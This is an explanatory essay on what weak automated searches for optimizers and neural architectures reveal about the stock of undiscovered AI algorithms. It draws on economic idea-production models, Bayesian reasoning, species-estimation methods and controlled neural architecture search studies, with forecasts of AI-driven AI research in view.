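# What weak searches reveal about the stock of undiscovered AI algorithms

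## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In 2023 a team at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, ran an automated search for a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network during training. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) and found a rule that the team named Lion. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that Lion reduced the compute needed for language modelling by up to half. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained with Lion and with the standard optimizer, AdamW, after tuning both with equal care. Lion was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better.

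This result may mean that few undiscovered ideas remain, since a long and expensive search found only a slight improvement on the old rule. Or there may be many better optimizers that this kind of search could not reach. The difference matters for forecasts of AI systems that do AI research, because a more insightful searcher could find a great deal if the search method was the weak point, but would find little if few ideas remain.

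### AI algorithms and how to measure a better one

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error (the loss), and calculates the gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to reduce the loss. Language models train on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

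An AI algorithm is the design of this process, as distinct from the chips and computing power used to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network's layers and connections. The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, for example, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses both to set the size of that weight's step. The training recipe covers the remaining choices, such as how large the steps are, how they shrink over time, how many examples go into each step and which data the network sees. Some definitions are broader. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, counts as "software" nearly everything other than hardware, including prompts and the "scaffolding" programs that let a finished model use tools.

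Researchers usually compare a new method with an established one, the baseline, and express the improvement as a speed-up, which is the amount of training the baseline needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the new method needs. Wen and colleagues use AdamW as the baseline. For each model size, they train it on different amounts of data D and fit the curve L(D) = aD^(−b) + c to the final loss. They then train a model with the rival optimizer on D_rival tokens and use the curve to find D_AdamW, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speed-up is D_AdamW / D_rival. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to match what the rival did with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

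The size of a speed-up depends on the unit used to measure it. An optimizer that needs 1.4 times fewer tokens than AdamW but spends 10 percent more computation on each has a speed-up in compute of only about 1.27. The baseline matters even more, because AdamW's results depend heavily on settings such as the step size. A team that tunes its own method carefully and AdamW carelessly will publish a speed-up that comes partly from the tuning.

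*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A speed-up in compute is therefore also a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and halving the compute doubles efficiency. Gains that work together multiply, so ten independent improvements of 7 percent nearly double efficiency. A single modest gain can therefore be worth having, and the total improvement still available depends heavily on how many more gains of that size are left to find.

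### How automated searches work

The survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), *Neural Architecture Search*, separates the search space from the strategy for exploring it and from the method of scoring candidates. The search space is the set of candidates that the search is able to express and try. People usually draw it up, often by starting from a design that already works and marking which parts may vary. For architectures, the task is to find the candidate a in the space A that gives the lowest value of

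L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) is the set of weights w that minimizes L_train(w, a).

The search trains each candidate until its weights fit the training data, then compares the candidates by their loss on data held back from training. The inner step, training, takes most of the compute because every candidate needs its own training run.

Random search draws candidates independently, scores them and keeps the best. The best of 1,000 candidates can be expected to rank in roughly the top 0.1 percent of the space, but it may score hardly better than a candidate in the middle.

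Evolutionary search starts with a population of scored candidates. The program picks a few at random, copies the best of them with a small random change (such as a different operation in one layer or one altered line of code), scores the copy and adds it to the population. It then discards the oldest or the worst candidate and repeats, often many thousands of times. This lets good changes accumulate, which random search does not. Both methods are blind in the sense that they use only scores, without any understanding of why a candidate works.

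Neural architecture search is automated search over the layout of a network's layers and connections. The term covers any search strategy, including random search, evolutionary search, and the use of a second network that learns to propose designs. Many searches vary only a small block of layers, called a cell, and build the whole network by stacking copies of the best cell found. Some methods avoid training each candidate from scratch by training one oversized network that contains them all.

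Even with these shortcuts, scoring thousands of candidates on full-sized training runs would take too much compute. Searchers instead use a proxy task, a small training problem whose results should carry over to the real one. The proxies Chen and colleagues used to find Lion took under 20 minutes on a single chip, while their target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. With a gap this large, scores on the proxy can keep rising while performance on larger tasks falls, because the candidates have come to fit the peculiarities of the small problem. The search will also discard any method that helps only at large scale, because it will look useless on the proxy.

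### Stock, yield and reach

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a search finds little. The stock is the set of undiscovered improvements to AI algorithms, weighted by how much each would help. The yield is the improvement a search finds for a given effort, measured against a stated baseline. A searcher's reach is the part of the stock it could find with unlimited effort. Experiments measure yield, but claims about how many good ideas remain are about the stock.

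Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple picture of how these fit together. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier AI systems. In their model undiscovered optimizations are apples on a tree, and an AI agent is a robot that picks quickly but only up to a certain height. Suppose the robot works alone, the share of the apples within its height is λ, and it finds them at rate q per unit of effort x. Writing S for the stock (they set it to 1), the yield is

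S × λ × (1 − e^(−qx)).

With more effort, the last factor approaches 1 and the yield levels off at Sλ, the number of apples within the robot's reach. A low yield can therefore come from a small stock, a short robot or too little picking, and we can't tell which from the yield alone. A longer search helps to rule out too little picking, because a yield that has stopped growing suggests that the robot has picked every apple it can reach. We still wouldn't know how many apples are out of reach.

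The yield also depends on the baseline. The same robot will gather many apples from an untouched tree and very few from one that people have picked for years, although it leaves fewer apples on the second tree. So a large yield from a crude starting point and a small yield from a polished one may reflect the same ability. A human discovery can also make further discoveries possible, so the stock can grow as well as shrink. Cunningham and Shetty set this complication aside, though it probably matters in practice.

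### Four readings of a small yield

**The landscape is fished out.** Fishing out is the economists' term for ideas becoming harder to find because earlier researchers have taken the easier ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, make the general case across several industries. Their best-known example is computer chips, where doubling the density of components every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the standard growth model of the economist Charles Jones, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

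R^γ × A^(−β),

where R is research effort and A is the level already reached. The second factor is the fishing-out term. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

This is a claim about rising difficulty, and it does not by itself mean that little is left to find. Anyone who infers that from a weak search is also assuming a ceiling on how much algorithms can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, and so cannot be improved by more than a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have far to go.

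**The searcher was weak.** On this view, better algorithms exist, but the searcher could not reach them. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that today's agents are good at making local adjustments to a design that already works, and worse at finding good designs that are very different. They expect each new generation of agents to advance the frontier quickly, find what it can, and then stall until a more capable generation arrives. The case for this reading is even stronger for blind search, which cannot notice that a failed candidate was nearly right or that a trick from another field might apply.

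**The space was narrow.** The people who designed the search space may have included only candidates that offer small gains. White and colleagues write that building expert knowledge into the space makes good candidates easier to find, but also introduces human bias and lowers the chance of finding anything truly novel. If the candidates all perform about equally well, even a perfect strategy will do little better than choosing at random, however many candidates there are. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier searches for optimizers fixed the quantities that a rule could use, and so could not change how the rule tracks past gradients. Such a change is an essential part of Lion, so those searches could not have found it.

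**Testing was the limit.** In this case, good ideas are plentiful, but there is too little computing power to find out which of them work at full size. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that this makes pre-training, the long first phase of training a language model, hard for agents to improve, because feedback is slow and takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the issue depends on whether ability and experimental compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in architecture. Forethought considers limited compute for experiments a serious obstacle but thinks plausible workarounds exist, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

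The four readings part ways over what happens when a stronger searcher arrives.

| Reading | Stronger searcher, same space and same compute | What else would raise the yield |
|---|---|---|
| Fished out | Little beyond what the weak searcher found, at a rising cost per gain | Much more effort, with falling returns |
| Weak searcher | A jump, followed by a new plateau | A further advance in the searcher |
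| Narrow space | Almost nothing | A wider or different space, even with the old searcher |
| Costly testing | Better proposals, but few more gains that hold up at scale | More compute for experiments, or cheaper tests that still predict results at full size |

Two pairs of rows are hard to tell apart in practice. A fished-out landscape and a narrow space look the same within a single search space, and only changing the space can separate them. If the stronger searcher is a system that writes its own code, it also searches a wider space, so any jump in results could come from either change. A weak searcher is also hard to distinguish from resource-intensive testing, because good researchers need fewer tests partly because they guess well. A fair comparison would hold the experimental budget fixed and count only the gains that survive at larger scale.

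A jump also might not show up in the overall pace of AI progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect the combined curve to look smooth, because new models appear every few months and people use them as assistants as well as letting them work on their own. A jump would be easier to see on a fixed problem that successive searchers have attempted from the same starting point. Different readings may well be right about different parts of AI. For example, a ceiling might explain the results for low-level chip programs, while costly testing might explain those for architectures.

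### Why forecasts need an answer

Modeling how AI improves AI requires estimates of how much is left to find and how fast finding it gets harder. Forethought measures the second with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. r is another way to express fishing out. In Jones's equation, A grows roughly as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, after an adjustment for researchers getting in each other's way, so r is 1/β.

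A value of r fitted to past human research describes the part of the tree that people have already picked. It does not measure the tree's height, and it may not hold for a searcher with a different reach. In the version of the apple-picking model where the robot grows by eating the apples it picks, progress sustains itself only if the apples just above the robot's current height are dense enough, and the robot has not yet searched there. Accordingly, a research note from METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in such forecasts.

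## How much a small yield can reveal about what remains

The simplest case is a search that finds nothing. How much this should change our estimate of the stock depends on how likely the search was to fail even if there were many algorithms left to find.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a search draws n candidates independently, and a share d of the candidates in its search space beat the baseline. This share is the density of good ideas in the space. Each draw misses with probability 1 − d, so the chance that all of them miss is

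(1 − d)^n ≈ e^(−nd).

The approximation is close whenever d is small, and nd is the number of good candidates the search should expect to draw.

If a search samples 2 million candidates and one in a billion is good, the expected number of finds is 0.002, and the search will find nothing 99.8 percent of the time. The space may still contain many good ideas. For example, there are 10^30 possible programs of 30 instructions if each instruction has ten options. If one in a billion is good, that makes 10^21 good programs, though many of them would be the same idea written in different ways.

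Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the stock. Take two hypotheses, "rich" (a density of one in a billion) and "fished out" (no good ideas left). Then

odds of "rich" after a failure = odds before × P(failure if rich) / P(failure if fished out).

Every search fails in a fished-out landscape, so the last probability is 1. If the odds of "rich" start out even, the failure of 2 million draws multiplies them by 0.998, and the probability of "rich" falls from 50 percent to 49.95 percent. The number of draws matters only because it affects the chance of success in a rich landscape. If that chance were 80 percent, failure would multiply the odds by 0.2, and the probability of "rich" would fall to about 17 percent.

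| Expected finds if the landscape is rich (nd) | Chance of finding nothing | Probability of "rich" after the failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 49.95% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.7% |

As the last row shows, finding nothing in n draws is good evidence against densities above 3/n, because at such densities the search would have found something at least 95 percent of the time. For 2 million draws the limit is 1.5 per million, and densities a thousand times lower remain almost as likely as they were before the search.

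Real searches depart from this calculation in two ways. First, a proxy task that wrongly rejects half of the good ideas halves nd. Second, the candidates in an evolutionary search are not independent. Most are small variations on a few parents, so two million of them may explore a much smaller part of the search space than two million random draws. But where good ideas lie close to fairly good ones, evolution will reach them far more often than random drawing would. The formula e^(−nd) doesn't apply to such a search, but the Bayesian step does, given some estimate of the search's chance of success in a space rich in good ideas.

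The chance that a search would succeed in a rich landscape is usually uncertain too. Suppose a searcher is equally likely to be capable, with an 80 percent chance of success in a rich landscape, or poor, with a 0.2 percent chance. One failure lowers the probability that the landscape is rich from 50 percent to only 37 percent. A second failure by the same searcher lowers it to 34 percent, and after five failures it is 33 percent and barely changes with more. Repeated failure is mostly evidence that the searcher is poor, so many failed searches of the same kind provide much less evidence about the landscape than their number suggests.

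When success is unlikely, a success is far more informative than a failure. Let "fished out" now mean that the density is a hundred times lower than in the rich case, rather than zero. The search of 2 million draws then has a 0.2 percent chance of a find if the landscape is rich and a 0.002 percent chance if it is fished out. One real find multiplies the odds that the landscape is rich by 100, which raises the probability from 50 to 99 percent. However, if noise makes one useless candidate in a million look good, 2 million tests will produce about two false finds, so a find counts only after it passes a fresh test, preferably at larger scale.

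### Yields that shrink without a ceiling

Most searches find something, and the puzzle is why the gains get smaller. Economists still build on the model that Kortum (1997) developed in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant over forty years while research employment rose sharply. In his model, researchers draw new techniques from a probability distribution and keep the best one so far. A draw is a breakthrough only if it beats the current best, which happens less often as the best improves.

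How much less often does not depend on the distribution. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working paper that preceded the article, gives the reasoning. Among the first i draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the i-th draw sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

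A thousand independent draws should produce about 7.5 records, and ten thousand only about 9.8. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves a related theorem that holds even for distributions with an upper limit. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. Improvements that become rarer during a search are therefore no sign of a ceiling, because independent draws would show the same pattern in any landscape.

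The size of the improvements does depend on the distribution. Suppose that the share of candidates better than x is e^(−x/s), an exponential tail with scale s. Candidates that beat the current best then beat it by s on average, however good the current best already is. Kortum notes that only the exponential distribution has this property. Multiplying the expected number of records by the average step gives the expected best of n draws,

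s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws adds about 2.3s, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds the same amount again but takes ten times as many extra draws. The gain per draw falls steeply even though this landscape has no upper limit.

Other distributions behave very differently. In a uniform distribution, candidates are spread evenly up to a fixed limit. In a Pareto distribution, the share of candidates better than x is x^(−β), so extremely good candidates are rare, but much less rare than under an exponential. Jones shows that the best of K draws grows like K^(1/β) for a Pareto, log K for an exponential and the square root of log K for a normal distribution. The table gives the expected best for an example of each.

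| Distribution of candidates | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Exponential, s = 1 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Pareto, β = 2 | 56 | 177 | 560 |

With enough data, one could try to estimate the tail from the sizes of successive improvements, but this method would miss a distant ceiling. Suppose candidate quality has an exponential tail with scale s, up to a hard limit of 20s. After a million draws the expected best is 14.4s, and nothing in the results points to the limit. Even without the limit, the expected best would reach 20s only after about 270 million draws. One could also mistake a local ceiling for a general one. The distribution describes only the candidates that one searcher draws from one space, so a clear ceiling there may not apply to other spaces.

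The tail also determines how much insight helps. In Jones's model new ideas are combinations of ingredients, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, so he has to explain how researchers could evaluate them all. One of his answers is that they can discard most bad combinations at a glance, much as a chess grandmaster seriously considers very few of the possible lines of play. A researcher who can reject 99 of every 100 candidates without running them, and who never rejects the best, does as well with 1,000 experiments as a blind search does with 100,000. The table shows that this improves the best result by about 0.1 percent under the uniform distribution and by 4.6s under the exponential, and makes it ten times as good under the Pareto. In a blind search, new records would become rarer at the same rate under all three distributions.

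It is an open question which tail describes ideas in general. Kortum needed a Pareto tail to get steady productivity growth from a constant number of patents, and US inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones points out that the number has since risen to 186,000 for US inventors in 2019, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. He takes this as support for thinner tails, in which each new idea is a small improvement and growth comes from the rapidly rising number of combinations. He acknowledges that changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, and patents across a whole economy are a weak guide to AI algorithms. But his mechanism may well apply to them too, because every new component doubles the number of possible combinations. A search restricted to the old components could then stop finding new algorithms while the total undiscovered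 stock was growing.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum also allows the distribution that researchers draw from to shift as they learn from earlier work. An automated search that keeps drawing from the same distribution misses this source of progress, so its falling yield would be a poor guide to the returns on human research.

### People and agents picking from the same tree

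When search is modeled as drawing from a distribution, searchers differ only in how many draws they make. Cunningham and Shetty's full apple-picking model also lets them differ in reach. People and an AI agent pick from the same tree, and people can reach every apple, while the agent can reach only those at or below its height, λ. F(λ) is the share of apples at or below that height. Spending on human and agent effort is x_H and x_A, and the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples are r_H and r_A.

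With each small unit of effort, people find a fixed proportion of the apples still on the tree. An apple therefore survives all the human effort so far with probability e^(−r_H x_H), which has the same form as the chance of a missed find. An apple within the agent's reach must also survive the agent's effort, which multiplies the probability by e^(−r_A x_A). Adding the low apples and the high ones gives the share still on the tree:

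remaining = F(λ) e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − F(λ)) e^(−r_H x_H).

Let R be e^(−r_H x_H), the share that people have not yet found. As the agent's effort grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so the agent's total gain approaches F(λ) × R.

The agent's yield can reveal only this product. Suppose people have picked half the apples on a tree and the agent can reach 10 percent of the rest. The agent eventually gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the original apples and leaves 0.45. If people have instead picked 95 percent and the agent can reach all the rest, it gains the same amount, 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, but leaves nothing. Watching the agent for longer would reveal its speed and the product F(λ) × R, but never the two factors separately.

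Cunningham and Shetty discuss starting an agent at different points in the history of an algorithm, such as nanoGPT, a public program for training a small language model. If their model held exactly, running the same agent from several points would show whether a small yield came from a small remaining stock or a weak agent. Suppose the agent gains 0.10 from an early version and 0.05 from a later one. Under their equation, people halved the remaining stock between the two versions. If the human gains in between came to 0.50, the stock fell from 1.00 to 0.50, and the agent can reach 10 percent of it. If they came to only 0.05, the stock fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and the agent can reach all of it.

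The calculation relies on people picking high and low apples at the same rate. If they pick the low ones first, the agent's gain will fall faster than the stock, and the estimate of what remains will be too small. An underestimate seems likely for AI research, where people also try simple changes before difficult ones.

A yield can also understate the agent's reach when the search stops for economic reasons. In the model, a laboratory with a limited budget first spends on agents, if they are the better buy at the start, and switches to people once a further dollar brings more that way. The switch comes when spending on agents reaches

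(1/r_A) × ln[F(λ)(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − F(λ)) r_H)].

If an agent finds apples ten times as fast as people for the same money and can reach 20 percent of them, the logarithm is ln 2.25. The agent has then picked about 56 percent of the apples within its reach when the laboratory stops paying for it. It could still have found the other 44 percent, but the laboratory stops because people now find more apples for the same money.

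Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves a lot out. It assumes that the chance of finding an apple doesn't depend on which others the searcher has already found. Real researchers use earlier finds to decide where to look next, and Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether this would change the implications much. The model also assumes that progress comes from thinking alone, and leaves out the cost of experiments and the compute they need. Anyone who fits it to real results may therefore mistake a shortage of compute for a low reach or a slow agent.

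They also regard the tree as a simplification of a search over a bumpy landscape, where altitude stands for performance. In the tree, each apple is a separate part of the problem, and the gains add up. In a general landscape, current altitude is not enough to predict how much a searcher can still gain, except in special cases such as Kortum's random draws. Two training recipes with the same loss may have very different room for improvement if one is near the top of a small hill and the other is low on the side of a large one.

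### Estimating the unseen from repeated finds

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. One method uses the species that turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next draw will be something new at

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

To see why, take one draw at random from the sample and pretend it came last. It would have been new only if no other draw in the sample was of the same kind. The chance of this is the share of draws whose kind appears exactly once in the sample.

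*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to an automated search for software faults. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library for reading images and counted the distinct paths the inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen below 1 in a million.

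A related formula estimates the total number of kinds by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, the formula estimated that the fuzzer had found 77.6 percent of the paths it could find. After a day, the estimate was about 98 percent, which implies a total of roughly 5,200 paths. The fuzzer had found 5,392 after a week, so the one-day estimate of the total was close but too low.

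Böhme says the estimates hold only for the fuzzer's own search space, meaning the inputs it can generate by randomly changing its starting files. The estimated total is the number of paths that the same fuzzer would find with unlimited time. Extrapolation can also underestimate what the fuzzer will find, because AFL builds on inputs that have already reached new code. Ten minutes into the run, it had covered 70.5 percent of the library's statements. Extrapolation predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. An evolutionary search for algorithms also builds on its successes, so a similar jump could follow a long period with few discoveries.

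This application of the estimator to AI algorithms is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that beat the baseline, and people sort them into distinct ideas, of which 20 appear only once. The next successful candidate then has about a 2 percent chance of containing a new idea. That makes the search look nearly exhausted, but if the searcher mostly proposes changes to the step size, the 2 percent applies to those changes. An idea the searcher would propose once in a billion tries adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if it would halve the cost of training. The estimate also depends on the sorting, since finer categories produce more ideas that appear only once.

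Comparing two searchers might seem to solve the problem. In capture-recapture, ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry marks. With n1 animals in the first catch and n2 in the second, the estimate is

total ≈ n1 × n2 / overlap.

If half of the animals in the second catch have marks from the first, the first catch probably contained about half of the population. In a hypothetical example with algorithms, if two searchers found 60 and 50 good ideas, with 30 in common, the estimated total would be 100.

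*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates. The population must not change between the two samples, marks must stay on and remain readable, the samples must be independent, and every member must have the same chance of capture. Research on algorithms probably breaks most of these assumptions. New discoveries make others possible, so the population grows, and people may not recognise the same idea in two different forms. The most damaging violation is of the equal-chance assumption, because some ideas are far easier to find than others.

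The error can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 good ideas, 100 easy to find and 900 hard. Two searchers work independently, and each finds any given easy idea with probability 0.5 and any given hard one with probability 0.01. Each should find about 59 ideas (50 easy and 9 hard), including about 25 that the other also finds. The formula gives 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139, which is about a seventh of the true number, because almost all the ideas they both find are easy ones.

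Shared habits make the error worse. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that when a case in one source is more likely to appear in another, the estimated total comes out too low. It gives French records as a likely example, because the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who report it to the other registers. Research teams that read the same papers and start from the same code are similarly likely to find the same algorithms, and so are two agents built on the same language model.

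Testing for such dependence requires at least three sources, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. Field tests confirm that the bias is common but not universal. *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation* compared estimators with reference populations reconstructed from field data, in which individual animals differed in how easy they were to catch. In the partly independent data, all but one of the estimators were too low in the first two periods. In the final period most were too high, though by then the reference population had probably missed some of the hard-to-catch animals.

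Estimates based on published research could err in the other direction. A team that rediscovers a known method usually has nothing to publish, so the visible overlap between teams is smaller than the real overlap, and the estimated total is too large. Automated searches with complete logs avoid this problem, so estimates based on them are more likely to be too low.

### Observations that separate a small stock from a weak search

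The most direct test is to put a stronger searcher on the same problem. In the apple-picking example where people had picked half the tree, raising the agent's reach from 10 to 30 percent brings a further gain of 0.10. On the tree that people and the first agent had picked bare, a stronger agent gains nothing. Both searchers need the same starting algorithm, budget and tests.

The stronger searcher's failure is informative only if it had a good chance of success. We can test this in advance by starting the searcher from an old version of an algorithm and counting how many of the improvements people later made it finds by itself. If it recovers most of them, we can give it a chance of success something like the 80 percent in the Bayesian example. The test is less reliable for language models, because they may have read about the later improvements during training. It is also weaker evidence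 of whether a searcher can find kinds of ideas that nobody has found yet.

Giving the same searcher a wider space tests whether the old space was too narrow. If the yield rises, the old boundaries were limiting it. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because a wider space usually contains a lower density of good ideas. For example, if a new space has ten times as many good candidates but a thousand times as many candidates overall, the density is 100 times lower. A random search that expected one find in the old space had a 63 percent chance of at least one. With the same budget, its chance in the new space is 1 percent. Failure in the wider space is therefore not very informative unless the budget grows along with the space or the searcher can ignore most of the additions.

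If someone else later beats an old search's best result from the same baseline and at the same scale, the old search left better methods undiscovered. Checking this requires no new experiment. If the old search space included the new method, the searcher was too weak, the effort was too small or the proxy task rejected the method. Otherwise the space was too narrow, as it was in the optimizer searches that could not produce Lion's method of tracking past gradients.

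This test is harder to interpret when a later method depends on a discovery or an amount of computing power that did not exist when the search ran, because the stock within reach has grown since then. The clearest cases are therefore later methods that use only components available at the time and work at the size the original search tested. A long period without better results is also evidence, but its strength depends on how many capable people tried to improve on the old result and whether their methods differed from those of the first search.

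## Searches over architecture spaces drawn by people

In the late 2010s, neural architecture search was one of the busiest fields in machine learning. Google's early searches took 2,000 GPU-days or more (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day) and produced image classifiers that rivalled the best hand-designed ones. By 2018, some methods needed only a few GPU-days. In 2019, four teams checked how much of this success came from the search itself. Their studies are old for this field but unusually well controlled.

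### How experts build a search space

Most of these searches varied only the repeated cell. A tiny cell might have two positions, each holding one of three operations. A 3×3 convolution calculates each output value from a small patch of the image, a 1×1 convolution uses a single point, and max-pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible cells if the two operations run one after the other, and 6 if they run side by side, since their order then doesn't matter. An optional shortcut that carries the input past both operations doubles the total from 15 to 30.

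One of the 30 cells has two 3×3 convolutions in a row with a shortcut around them. This is essentially the building block of ResNet, a network that people had already designed by hand. The other 29 rearrange the same parts. None contains attention, the operation that lets a language model relate distant words, because it isn't an option for either position.

Experts also decide nearly everything outside the cell, including how many copies to stack, where to shrink the image and how to train the network. A search in such a space starts from years of human work, so only what it adds to that work counts as its discovery.

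### A complete census of one space

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every network in a space of this kind. Each cell has up to five operations, chosen from the same three, and at most nine connections. They chose these limits so that they could train every network and still include cells like those of ResNet and Inception, another hand-designed network. There are about 510 million ways to write down such a cell, but many are invalid or describe the same calculation, which leaves about 423,000 distinct cells.

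Each network stacks nine copies of its cell in the same skeleton. Ying and colleagues trained the networks with the same settings to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained every network three times at each of four training lengths, which produced more than 5 million trained models and took over 100 TPU-years of computation.

Most of the networks classified more than 90 percent of the test images correctly. The best cell averaged 94.32 percent, against 93.12 percent for the ResNet-like cell and 92.95 percent for the Inception-like one. The best of the 423,000 designs therefore made about 17 percent fewer errors than the hand-designed ResNet-like cell, and no search of this space could have found a larger improvement.

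Ying and colleagues had all the results in a table, so they could replay search methods without training anything. They ran each method 500 times, with a budget equivalent to 115 TPU-days per run. For roughly the first 25 architectures, evolutionary search did no better than random search. After that it did better, reaching random search's final accuracy about five times faster and continuing to improve.

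Evolution had the advantage because similar cells tend to perform similarly. The resemblance fades only after about six changes to a cell, and 35 percent of the space lies within six changes of one of the best cells. A random draw finds one of the best cells only about once in 50,000 tries. Two other methods scored cells after shorter training runs to save compute, but they didn't get the usual speed-up. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between a cell's rank after short training and its rank after long training.

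### Leading methods against random choice

Published comparisons with random search had often been unfair. In ENAS, a leading method, a second network proposes architectures and learns from their scores. The ENAS paper compared the method with a single random architecture. DARTS blends all the operations that could fill a position in the network and adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. The DARTS paper tried 8 random architectures on one task and 24 on another.

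Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. Their version trains many random architectures briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats the selection. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, it tried over 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days. The best reached a perplexity of 56.4 (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). DARTS scored 55.9 when they ran it themselves, and ENAS had a published score of 56.3, which they could not reproduce.

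On CIFAR-10, random search tried over 700 architectures. The best one had an average error of 3.03 percent over ten training runs and 2.85 percent in its best run, against a published 2.89 percent for ENAS. DARTS did better, averaging 2.78 percent. The differences between methods were about as large as the chance variation between repeats of the same search. A second version of random search, which needed less computation to score candidates, beat DARTS on the Penn Treebank with a perplexity of 55.5, but got a worse 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated it with different random seeds.

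Random search still selects the best of its candidates. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) removed that selection too in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They ran each search method ten times and compared the resulting architectures with ones picked at random from the same space and trained in the same way. On the Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.1 on held-out text. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6, and NAO, which learns to predict an architecture's performance from its description, 62.0. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.48 percent accuracy and the best method, NAO, averaged 96.86 percent. The small leads of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 were statistically significant.

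Either the architectures in these spaces were all about equally good, or the methods were missing better ones. To find out which, Yu and colleagues ran the methods on spaces where they already knew the best architecture. The first space had only 32 possible cells for a small language model, and they trained each cell ten times. The cells differed a good deal, with an average test perplexity of 67.2 and a best of 62.6. In ten runs each, none of the three methods found the best cell, and DARTS never found one of the top five. Ten random picks would have had about an 82 percent chance of including a top-five cell.

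The second was the census space of Ying and colleagues. If a method's best result in ten runs has rank r among 423,624 architectures, the chance that it beats ten random picks is

(1 − r / 423,624)^10.

NAO's best architecture ranked about 19,500th, in the top 5 percent, but the best of ten random picks would beat it 38 percent of the time. It also came from the random batch that NAO starts its search with.

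| Method | Best rank, shared weights | Chance of beating ten random picks | Best rank, full training | Chance of beating ten random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | about 19,500 | 62% | 3,543 | 92% |
| DARTS | 57,079 | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| ENAS | 96,939 | 7% | 4,610 | 90% |

The right half of the table shows what went wrong. All three methods save compute through weight sharing, which scores every candidate inside one oversized network. Yu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the true ones, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was −0.004 in the 32-cell space and 0.195 in the census space. When they gave NAO and ENAS results from full training instead, both reached roughly the top 1 percent.

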